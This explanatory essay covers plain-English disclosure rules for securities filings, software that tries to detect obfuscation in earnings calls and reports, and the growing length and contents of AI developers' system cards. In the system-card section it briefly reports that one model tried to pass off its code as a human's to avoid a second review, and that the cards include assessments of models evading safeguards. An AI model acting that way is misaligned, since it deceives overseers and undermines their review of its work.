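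A looser standard applies to the rest of the prospectus. Companies must write it clearly and concisely, and should avoid vague boilerplate, unexplained legal text and repetition. IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016) quotes the SEC as saying that it extended the plain English rules to periodic reports in 2005. In a 10-K, the rules mainly affect the risk factors. They don't cover the management discussion, where Li found the largest difference in reading difficulty between loss-making and profitable companies.

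The rule concerns style, so a company can follow it and still make a risk hard to find. After receiving comments, the SEC decided not to limit the length of the summary or the number of risk factors, and not to make companies rank their risks. A company could describe its most serious risk in plain words after 40 trivial ones. Since 2020, companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors have had to add a summary of no more than two pages.

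SEC staff enforce the rule when they review a prospectus. They send the company comments on unclear passages, and they can do spot checks for plain English alone. If a company has made no genuine effort to comply, staff can ask the Commission not to bring forward the date its registration takes effect, which delays the sale. FindLaw's *Plain English Comes to M & A Disclosure* says staff enforce the rule vigorously and ask for plain English throughout the document.

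The SEC can't hold up a sale over an unclear 10-K in the same way, because a company that files one isn't asking to sell anything. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires the SEC to review each listed company at least once every three years. If staff find a passage unclear, they write to the company and keep writing until they are satisfied.

### Clearer for a few years

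In the 10-Ks that Li studied, the median Fog score dropped in the years after 1999. After 2002 it rose sharply, and reports became harder to read than before the rule. Reports also grew longer throughout the period. The drop came mainly from the management discussion, though the rule did not cover it. Some companies may have followed the SEC's advice to use plain English everywhere, but something else may have changed in those years.

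Prospectuses are a better place to look for an effect. In *Regulating Substance Through Form*, McClane (2018) studied 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings between 1996 and 2010. A program counted features that the SEC's rule and handbook recommend or discourage, such as the active voice, long sentences and superfluous words. McClane put the counts on a common scale and combined them into one score.

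The scores were fairly stable until January 1998, when the SEC announced the rule, and then rose steeply. This timing is good evidence that the rule changed how lawyers wrote. Scores rose in every section, including those exempt from the six principles. They peaked in mid-2000 and then gradually fell, except in the section on how the company would spend the money. In the management discussion, they fell well below their level before the rule.

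The scores measure how closely lawyers followed the SEC's list, not how well investors understood the prospectuses. A lawyer can split a long sentence in two without explaining anything better. Over the same period, the average prospectus grew from just under 40,000 words to just over 100,000.

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, studied prospectuses and 10-Ks from 1994 to 2009 and also concluded that the rule had a substantial effect. After 1998, companies were more likely to improve the style of their 10-Ks before selling new shares. They may have wanted to please investors or expected SEC staff to look at their filings more closely. Companies with better governance were also more likely to follow the SEC's advice, so the companies most inclined to obscure their results may have responded least.

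Mutual funds often fail to meet the standard. *Promise & Peril of Plain English* examined all the summary prospectuses that funds filed between 2010 and 2020 and found that many were long and hard to read. The documents were clearer for funds with good past returns and less clear for funds whose risk had increased. Companies with bad results also tend to write less clear 10-Ks. A riskier strategy may take more explaining, but the explanation matters most in a summary for ordinary investors.

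### Comparing documents the rule did and didn't affect

A change over time is weak evidence of a rule's effect, because other things change too. The technology boom ended in 2000, Enron collapsed in 2001 and Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002. Each could have changed what companies had to explain. The companies selling shares in 1999 were also very different from those selling shares in 2003.

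A comparison group helps separate these influences. Suppose the average Fog score of prospectuses covered by a rule falls from 19.2 to 18.7, while the average for similar documents outside the rule falls from 19.0 to 18.6. The first drop is 0.5 points, but 0.4 points of it would probably have happened anyway, so we should attribute only 0.1 to the rule. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

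Samuel Bonsall and Brian Miller found such a comparison in the bond market, which they describe in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?* (2016). When the rule began, some companies had a shelf registration, a prospectus already on file that they could keep using for later bond sales. Companies without one had to write a new prospectus in plain English, and the readability of their prospectuses improved by nearly 9 percent relative to the median before the rule. This is the best evidence that the rule made documents clearer.

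Credit ratings for these companies also became more favourable, and the two main rating agencies disagreed less often. Bonsall and Miller report that yields on the new bonds narrowed by nearly 24 percent, presumably meaning the extra yield over safer bonds. That seems a lot for a 9 percent improvement in readability. In their wider sample, a company moving from the 75th percentile of difficulty to the median would save about $440,000 a year on a $430 million bond, or only a tenth of a percentage point.

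Companies with shelf registrations also tended to be larger and to have more analysts following them. The rule took effect in October 1998, during a credit-market crisis, when lenders may have treated large and small companies differently. Bonsall and Miller got similar results after reweighting the groups to make them more alike, and found no such effect when they repeated the test on years before the rule. The evidence for the rule's effect on prospectuses is still more convincing than the estimated size of its effect on borrowing costs.

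### When guidance produces more boilerplate

The SEC was less successful when it tried to reduce boilerplate in the management discussion. In 2003 it issued guidance that warned companies against repetitive, copied language there. McClane compared that section with the other sections of the same prospectuses, using a standard measure of how similar two texts are:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / [√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …)]

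Here a₁ and b₁ are the number of times the first word appears in each text. Suppose one text contains "demand" twice and "weather" once, and another contains "demand" once and "weather" twice. Their similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Two texts with no words in common score zero. The measure ignores word order, so companies with similar businesses can score highly without copying, but McClane got consistent results with a method that takes order into account.

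After the guidance, similarity in the management discussion, if anything, rose relative to the other sections. McClane found this when following the investment banks that sold the shares, or those banks' lawyers, from one sale to the next, but not when following the companies' own lawyers. McClane suggests that lawyers who expected closer scrutiny retreated to wording the SEC had already accepted.

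Another plausible explanation is that Sarbanes-Oxley had led to many new disclosure rules at about the same time. McClane sets these rules aside because they did not mention boilerplate, but a rule can produce boilerplate without mentioning it. Dyer and colleagues found that companies often met new requirements with generic text. If the new rules affected the management discussion more than other sections, copying there would have risen faster even without the guidance.

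Copying also saves money. Legal bills were $39,600 to $52,000 lower with an extra 10 percentage points of similarity. But when the extra copying was in the risk factors, the average company sold its shares for roughly $5 million to $6 million less than investors were willing to pay on the first day of trading. Investors may have valued these companies lower because their writing was vague, or the companies may have been harder to value for other reasons. McClane found no comparable saving from ignoring the plain English principles, so cost probably doesn't explain why companies followed them less over time. Compliance may have faded because the SEC turned its attention to other things.

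Closer enforcement can also make managers say less elsewhere. *The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* (Li, Rogo and colleagues, 2023) examines letters in which SEC staff used earnings calls to check annual reports. In 2015, for example, staff told the manufacturer Barnes Group that its annual report lacked management's views on future trends, although managers had given specific expectations on a call. After such letters, executives said less and covered fewer topics on calls than executives at similar companies whose letters did not mention calls. Share prices also took longer to reflect these companies' earnings news. The SEC may have improved the annual reports, but investors lost some of what managers used to tell them voluntarily.

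### What auditors do with the prose

Clear writing can still be slanted, and auditors are not responsible for correcting the slant. International standards require them to check the text against the audited figures and against what they learned during the audit. Auditors ask the company to correct any serious error they find, but they give no opinion on whether the text is balanced or easy to follow.

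If the accounts show that profit fell from $50 million to $40 million, an auditor should object to a letter that gives this year's profit as $50 million. The auditor has much weaker grounds to object to a letter that spends three pages on a new product and mentions the fall once, near the end. Enron's claim that 2000 was "a success by any measure" would also be hard to test against accounts.

Companies can pay for more assurance on other documents, at one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary audit, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the information is free of material misstatement. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible, and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement.

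For example, a company might report that it emitted 95,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask how staff calculated the figure and compare it with last year's figure and this year's output. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also visit factories, test the meters and trace a sample of fuel purchases back to the invoices.

The EU requires limited assurance for the sustainability reports of large companies. The auditor has to consider whether the report follows the EU's reporting standards, which require information to be neutral and understandable. An auditor could therefore object to a slanted sustainability report on grounds that would not apply to an American management discussion. But in limited assurance the auditor mostly asks questions, and may not discover what the company omitted. In early 2026 the EU dropped its plan for a possible move to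 reasonable assurance and restricted the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

It is hard to tell whether assurance makes sustainability reports less biased, because companies in most countries have long been able to choose whether to buy it. A company with little to hide has less reason to avoid an auditor, so its report might be more balanced even if the auditor changed nothing. A company with a poor reputation might buy assurance to look trustworthy, which would bias a comparison of assured and unassured reports the other way. The EU's new thresholds may allow a better test, because researchers could compare companies just above them with companies just below.

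### The law on AI safety documents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that sets out the risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card.

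The act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

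This provision resembles the SEC's rule against untrue statements and misleading omissions, and it probably has similar limits. A developer that reported only the tests its model passed might be misleading readers about catastrophic risk, but one that reported a failed test in a dense paragraph on page 140 probably would not be. The act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the provision leaves out most of the everyday problems that system cards cover, such as flattery and factual errors. The act also requires developers to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously", which concerns where readers can find them, but it sets no standard for plain language or for the balance between good and bad results.

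The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each model that might pose a systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only when that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive information. The Code has no plain English standard like the SEC's.

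Both sets of rules also cover changes to a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that California requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The EU's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and developers must give the AI Office the update within five business days.

A developer could meet either duty with a general statement, such as that it had made its safeguards "less prescriptive". Readers would know the reason for the revision but not which promises the developer had weakened. Zhu, who counted how often developers leave such changes unidentified, proposes that they list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would also work, although readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Zhu's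 proposal would probably help readers more than a rule about sentence length, because an unlisted change is harder to notice than a difficult sentence.

### Reporting standards and independent audits

A reporting standard could make omissions easier to spot in system cards too. Under STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers would give enough detail about a test for outsiders to judge the result, including how they built and scored the test, how hard they tried to get the model to perform well, and how human experts did on the same questions. If every card followed the same list, a reader could see at once if a developer had left out the human comparison. The first version covers chemical and biological risks.

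*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar requirement for research papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list every safety claim, state its scope and identify the evidence needed to check it. If they claimed that outside testers found no dangerous increase in a user's ability to make a weapon, they would have to say what counted as dangerous, how the testers worked and which version of the model they tested.

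Some of this evidence could help people build weapons, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would let authors show it to approved reviewers in confidence. If even that were too risky, authors could mention the claim but not use it to argue that the model was safe enough to release. Applied to a system card, this would stop a developer from basing a confident conclusion on tests that nobody outside the company could examine. It might also make long cards longer, since full details of a test take more space than a score.

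Complete details are little use if they are false, and readers of a system card usually can't check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors get access to confidential records, staff and the inner workings of models. The auditors would verify developers' safety claims and judge developers' practices against company policies, the law and industry best practice. With that access, they could find out whether a developer had softened or withheld a bad result.

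Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI, and the next level, which gives auditors more access and a wider view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Readers would therefore need to know the level of an audit as well as its conclusion, just as they need to know whether an auditor gave limited or reasonable assurance.

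AI auditors would also face problems that financial auditors have partly solved. No rules on which safety tests a developer must run are as settled as the accounting rules on which losses a company must report. A developer can change its model within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement and public disclosure of financial ties, and call for research into other ways to pay auditors.

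An audit could confirm every sentence in a system card without making the card easier to read. A reader with half an hour might learn more from a few pages written by the auditor, who has no product to sell. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, with a summary or redacted version for the public.

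## Can software detect obfuscation?

Software can detect some features of obfuscation, such as answers that avoid the question, almost as consistently as people can. It is much worse at identifying companies that have something to hide. A program that detects these features well may be useless for identifying such companies, though researchers sometimes treat the two as one task.

### What the labels measure

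To train or test a detector, researchers need examples labeled as obfuscated or not. Companies don't admit which of their paragraphs are meant to obscure, so researchers use substitutes for these labels. The table shows three common ones.

| Target | Source of the labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive answers | People or language models judge whether an answer addressed the question | An open refusal can count as evasive |
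| Later restatements | The company later corrects its published accounts | Managers may not have known about the error |
| Needless length | A language model summarises the document, and whatever it leaves out counts as needless | The missing text may have mattered |

Software that detects restatements should flag a call in which a manager gives direct answers based on figures that turn out to be wrong. It should not flag a call in which a manager dodges every question about a lawsuit but the company's accounts are correct. Software that detects evasive answers should do the opposite.

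### Early attempts to spot deceptive calls

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, collected 29,663 transcripts of earnings calls from 2003 to 2007 and labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious restatement of the results it had discussed. They tried four definitions of "serious". The loosest required only a sign such as a change of auditor or a late filing, and covered about 14 percent of calls. The strictest required the SEC to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement, and covered less than 2 percent.

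A program then counted words in categories that psychologists had linked to lying. On deceptive calls, executives used more phrases that appeal to general knowledge, such as "you know", and mentioned shareholder value less often. Chief executives also used more extreme positive words, such as "fantastic", and fewer words that express anxiety.

Researchers usually score such a program by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen deceptive call above a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. Larcker and Zakolyukina's programs scored between 0.57 and 0.67, which was at least as good as models based on accounting figures. The highest score was for chief financial officers, under the strictest definition of deception.

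When the programs flagged the most suspicious half of the calls, their accuracy was 51 to 53 percent. Under the strictest definition, even a perfect program would have reached only about 52 percent, because nearly all the calls in the flagged half had to be truthful. Under the loosest definition, a perfect program could have reached 64 percent, so 53 percent is a poor result. Flagging only the most suspicious tenth raised accuracy under the strictest definition to 89 percent, but a program that declared every call truthful would have been right 98 percent of the time.

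### Why most flags are wrong

Accuracy is misleading here because serious deception is rare, which also makes most flags wrong. Suppose 2 percent of documents are deceptive, and a program catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 documents:

- 200 are deceptive, and the program flags 160 of them.
- 9,800 are honest, and the program flags 980 of them.

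Only 160 of the 1,140 flags, or about 14 percent, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the program could flag no more than about 1.6 percent of the honest documents.

In Larcker and Zakolyukina's study of conference calls, 1.7 percent of finance chiefs' calls were deceptive under the strictest definition. When the program flagged the most suspicious tenth of calls, it caught 27 percent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the truthful ones, so only 4.7 percent of its flags were correct. A flag still nearly tripled the probability that a call was deceptive. Flags could therefore help a regulator decide which calls to examine first, but they would be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

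### Comparing a filing with last year's

A program can also look for changes in a company's text without judging whether anyone is lying. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. Financial tables usually print last year's figures beside this year's, but to see how the text has changed, a reader has to find the old report and compare the two.

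The medical products company Baxter is an example of what such a reader might find. In its 10-K for 2008, Baxter said that "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pumps were possible. A year later, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the pump almost three times as often. The share price did not react when Baxter filed the later report in February 2010. About two months after that, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening control of such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20 percent in the two weeks around these articles.

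Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern across listed companies. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their filings least, and bet against those that changed them most, would have earned an extra 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month over the following year. For changes to the risk factors, the gain was as high as 1.88 points a month. Share prices did not move when the filings came out, and the later losses did not reverse. About 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone, and the positive ones tended to precede higher returns.

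This is good evidence that investors overlooked changes in the text, at least until 2014, but it is weak evidence of obfuscation. Baxter published its warning, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies add bad news partly because shareholders may sue them for leaving it out. Comparing filings is still one of the more useful things software can do, because a reader can check each change by looking at two sentences, which isn't possible with a deception score.

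### Answers that avoid the question

Language models have made it practical to judge whether an answer responds to its question, which word counts can't do. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) sorts answers from earnings calls into three categories. A direct answer addresses the core of the question, an intermediate one gives related information but sidesteps the core, and a fully evasive one ignores the question, refuses to answer or goes off topic. Ma and colleagues first tried five categories, but annotators did not agree well enough on them.

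Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the training examples independently. They disagreed on 16 percent, and for those a panel of the same two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. In the disputed cases, Claude chose "direct" 53 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57 percent of the time, so a detector trained on one model's labels would have learned to favour the same labels as that model.

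Ma and colleagues used 84,000 of these examples to train a small model, Eva-4B, and tested it on 1,000 answers that a person had labelled. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of real cases a program finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Averaged over the three categories, Eva-4B scored 84.9 percent, Gemini 84.6, Claude 84.4 and GPT-5.2 80.9. Newer models may do a little better, but there isn't much room for improvement, because when a second person labelled 100 of the answers, the two people agreed on 89.

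Eva-4B did best on fully evasive answers, with an F1 of 92 percent. But this category includes open refusals such as "we don't provide that granularity", which make clear that the analyst won't get an answer. Intermediate answers are closer to obfuscation because they can be mistaken for a response. Eva-4B scored only 80 percent on them, and they accounted for 10 of the 11 disagreements between the two people.

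About half of Eva-4B's errors were direct answers that it classed as intermediate, typically because the manager had used a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. One manager, asked whether something was still expected to happen, replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human annotator classed this answer as direct, but Eva-4B classed it as intermediate. A company that relied on such a detector might learn to sound more certain than it is.

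The test also contained equal numbers of each category, but a 2021 study that Ma and colleagues cite found that managers fail to answer only about 11 percent of questions. If Eva-4B finds 92 percent of fully evasive answers in the balanced test, and 92 percent of its flags there are correct, only about three-quarters of its flags would be correct when 11 percent of answers are fully evasive.

### Grading vague statements

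Language models can also grade specificity, meaning how far a text gives checkable particulars. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, had Gemini 3 Flash grade what UK-listed companies said about AI in 9,821 annual reports. The grades for statements about risk were:

- **Boilerplate:** "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business."
- **Moderate:** The company names an area of risk, such as AI regulation, but doesn't explain how it could cause harm or what the company is doing about it.
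- **Substantive:** The company explains the risk and gives concrete measures, such as spending £5 million to make three AI systems comply with EU law by a stated date.

The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports were graded substantive on it. Most of the others that mentioned the risk were graded moderate, and only about a tenth of all the reports that mentioned it were pure boilerplate.

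The 4.3 percent probably understates how many companies said something specific. Each report received the most common grade among its passages, so a report with one detailed paragraph and three vague ones counted as moderate. The grades are also approximate. Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages that one person had labelled. It found 97 percent of the passages about AI risk, and 82 percent of the passages it labelled as risk were about risk. But recognising the subject of a passage is easier than deciding whether its details are substantive.

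Readers also can't tell from a low grade why a company was vague. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that some companies may be trying to avoid legal liability, while others may not yet have worked out what the risk is.

### What a recording can predict

Some researchers think that the way managers speak can reveal what they are trying to hide. In *Lie to Me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) used recordings of 1,039 earnings calls to try to predict which companies would notify the SEC within two years that a report would be late. Companies did so after 212 of the calls. One language model read the transcripts and completed a 45-item checklist, with items such as whether the manager gave a number or refused to answer. Another model, trained on spoken conversation, processed the audio.

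| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Checklist applied to the transcript | 0.55 |
| Length of the call | 0.71 |
| Sound | 0.90 (0.85 on average over three runs) |
| Sound and checklist together | 0.90 |
| Sound from a different call | 0.48 |

Chen and Zhang conclude that the sound of a conversation reveals evasiveness that the words don't. But the sound predicted late filings, not evasiveness. Only the checklist measured evasiveness directly, and it barely did better than guessing. The last row shows that the useful information was specific to each recording, but a poor phone line and the number of people speaking are also specific to each recording. Length alone scored 0.71, so late filers' calls clearly differed in ordinary ways too.

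The system would also be less useful in practice than its results on this sample suggest. Late filings followed 20 percent of the calls in the sample, but only about 3 percent of the 6,641 calls Chen and Zhang started with. At that lower rate, a larger share of flags would be false alarms.

### Do the words add anything to public information?

Chen and Zhang did not check whether the recordings predicted anything that investors couldn't already infer from a company's size or losses. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) checked this for transcripts. It matched 109 calls that came before restatements with 218 calls by other companies, all from the same quarter as their match and most from the same industry.

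A program that analysed the words in the transcripts had an AUC of 0.628, about what Larcker and Zakolyukina's programs had achieved. But a program that used only public facts, such as the company's size, age, losses and earlier late filings, scored 0.651. Adding the words to these facts did not improve the score. With so few restatements, this estimate is uncertain. The true effect of adding the words could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.11, so the test can't rule out a useful gain.

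Much of what the program had learned from the words was the type of company. In 2021, SEC staff issued a statement about accounting at special-purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money to buy a private business. Many of these companies then restated their accounts. A program could predict these restatements by recognising such a company, even if its managers had been frank. Without the cases related to these shells, the score fell to 0.562, which could be due to chance.

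Efe and colleagues also had a language model rate how directly managers answered questions. These ratings did not clearly predict restatements either (AUC 0.572), as we would expect if many restatements correct honest mistakes.

Language models raise a further problem, because their training data may include what happened after the calls. Efe and colleagues removed the names of companies and people from the transcripts and gave them to a larger model, which scored 0.665. But the model still gave the exact stock ticker for 66 percent of the transcripts when asked to identify the companies. Given only a company's name and the date of the call, it scored 0.651, almost as well as with the transcript. The model came out in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data may have covered them. A fairer test would use a model trained before the events, or calls held after the model's training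 ended.

### The withdrawn study of needless length

A language model's summary might seem a good way to find out how much of a report is padding. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, proposed a measure of this kind:

bloat = (length of original − length of summary) / length of original

Kim and colleagues measured bloat as the share of a document's length that ChatGPT removed when summarizing it, so a 10,000-word report reduced to 2,000 words had 80 percent bloat. They reported that the summaries explained share price reactions better than the original documents did, and that prices reflected information less efficiently at companies with bloated reports. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 because a co-author's independent attempt to replicate key results did not support them. Neither the paper nor the failed replication establishes whether bloat harms investors.

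Other researchers have adopted the measure. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Burduli and Kramer applied it to 7,786 documents in which US companies explained their executives' pay. The summaries left out 87.4 percent of the text on average, which the researchers take as a sign of high redundancy. But any summary leaves out most of a document, and how much it leaves out depends on the model and its instructions. Summaries twice as long would have lowered the average bloat to 74.8 percent without any change to the documents.

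The model also summarised long documents in separate chunks, so it could not detect repetition between them. To check whether the omitted text was needless, researchers could give some people the summary and others the full document, then test whether both groups can answer the same questions about the executives' pay.

### Companies write for the software

Companies can also change what they write once they know programs will read it. Automated downloads of 10-Ks and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

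Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for programs to process and avoided language that algorithms would count as negative. To test whether machine readers were the cause, Cao and colleagues used two events that changed how programs measured tone: the publication of Loughran and McDonald's word list in 2011 and the release of the language model BERT in 2018. The results suggest that companies were adapting to the software.

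A manager who writes "court case" instead of "litigation" gives a human reader the same information but avoids a word on Loughran and McDonald's negative list. A company's abnormal tone, the part of its tone that its circumstances don't explain, may therefore partly reflect how well its writers know the list. Publishing a detector lets other researchers check it, but also lets a company run its drafts through it and reword whatever it flags.

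Companies may also respond by saying less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models a company that knows its prospects and decides whether to publish them. In the model, human readers sometimes miss what the company publishes. An AI reader never misses it, but when the company doesn't publish its prospects, the AI sometimes mistakes unrelated text for a statement about them.

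These mistakes give the company two reasons to withhold disappointing news. The AI may attribute a good forecast to a company that made none, which makes silence safer. Investors who know about such errors also trust every forecast less, so the company gains less by publishing. A company whose news was only just good enough to publish will now withhold it.

After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds, who were presumably more likely to use AI, issued fewer forecasts than other companies. The difference was 19.8 percent of the average rate. Share prices absorbed information faster at these companies, but the total amount of information they reflected did not clearly increase.

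The companies may have had another, honest reason to stop forecasting. Those with technically trained analysts may also be the ones whose business AI disrupted most, so their managers may have been unable to predict next year's profit. Bertomeu acknowledges that the data can't fully rule this out.

A program that compares a company's press releases over time can sometimes detect that a forecast was left out, which a program that grades the text of a single release can't do. For example, if a company has published a profit forecast every quarter for three years and then stops, the earlier releases reveal the omission.

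## How long, hedged and specific are AI system cards, and how has that changed?

Anthropic's system cards grew from a little over 40 pages in early 2025 to 319 in June 2026, and the card for the successor model had 212. OpenAI's cards have not grown since 2023, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages. No study has tracked how hedged the cards are, and the few measurements of how specific they are mostly cover a single point in time.

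### Page counts

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues) lists the lengths of OpenAI's cards, starting with a single page for GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has 120 pages by Willison's count in *System Card*, nearly three times as many as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card for Claude 3.5 has only six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026).

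| Developer | Models | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 2024 | 52 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | 33 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 31 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 (assessment only) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | Just over 40 |
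| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 120 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 145 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 17 |

Anthropic's cards grew nearly eightfold in under a year and a half, whereas the median 10-K took about 17 years to double. Anthropic published four cards in the twelve weeks from June 9, 2026, and the three in the table total 676 pages. Even a regular reviewer of the cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of the longest one.

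### What fills the pages

The contents lists of three Anthropic *System Cards* (2026) show how each card's pages are divided among its sections: the cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for Sonnet 5, and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Subject | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons | 42 | 18 | 31 |
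| Hacking ability | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, users' wellbeing and bias | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Safety when acting as an agent | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 119 | 31 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 17 | 27 |
| General capabilities | 56 | 30 | 40 |
| Appendix | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | **319** | **145** | **212** |

Two subjects account for about three-quarters of the added pages. The alignment assessment grew from about 29 pages in the Claude 4 card to 119 in the Fable 5 card. The Fable 5 card also has 56 pages on general capabilities, such as coding and legal work, while the Claude 4 card ended with tests of hacking ability. An investor choosing between AI companies might want the capability results, but readers can learn little from them about whether the safeguards work.

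The alignment assessment also accounts for most of the later fall. The Fable 5 card has 56 pages on the model's internal workings, how far to trust the assessment, and the model's ability to evade safeguards. Anthropic covered the same subjects in 12 pages of the Fable 5.1 card. The page counts don't show whether Anthropic ran fewer tests, reported them more briefly or moved some of the results elsewhere.

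Anthropic ran fewer tests on Sonnet 5, which is partly why its system card is easier to read than Fable 5's. Because Anthropic already had more capable models, it used only automated tests for chemical and biological risks and left out expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour) and trials with human participants.

### Why the counts mislead

A long card may cover several models. The Claude 4 card covers two, and the GPT-5 card describes a system of six models but focuses on two. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic had to test some things twice.

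Appendices and examples also add pages. The whole appendix to the Sonnet 5 card is a list of websites that the model was blocked from visiting during two tests so that it couldn't look up the answers. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic gives about a page each to five mistakes the model made while working, including one in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Summarizing the five mistakes in a sentence would have made the card shorter but less informative.

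A system card may be short because it is an addendum to earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 in 27 pages because the model's safeguards were largely the same as those described in the two previous cards, so readers need all three for the full account.

Developers also put material in documents other than the system card. Anthropic publishes separate Risk Reports on all its models and uses system cards to explain how a new model changes the latest assessment. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* reports that Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its safety framework. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card as sections of a website, so it has no fixed page count, and issued a separate *Safety overview*.

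Page counts can differ even for the same card. Khuu and colleagues give both 60 and 64 pages for GPT-5's. Word counts would measure length better if researchers counted tables and appendices separately and included the related reports.

### Short and missing cards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared seven developers' documents in July 2025 and counted the pages on each kind of test.

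| Models | Whole card | General safety tests | Dangerous capabilities | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 10.5 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
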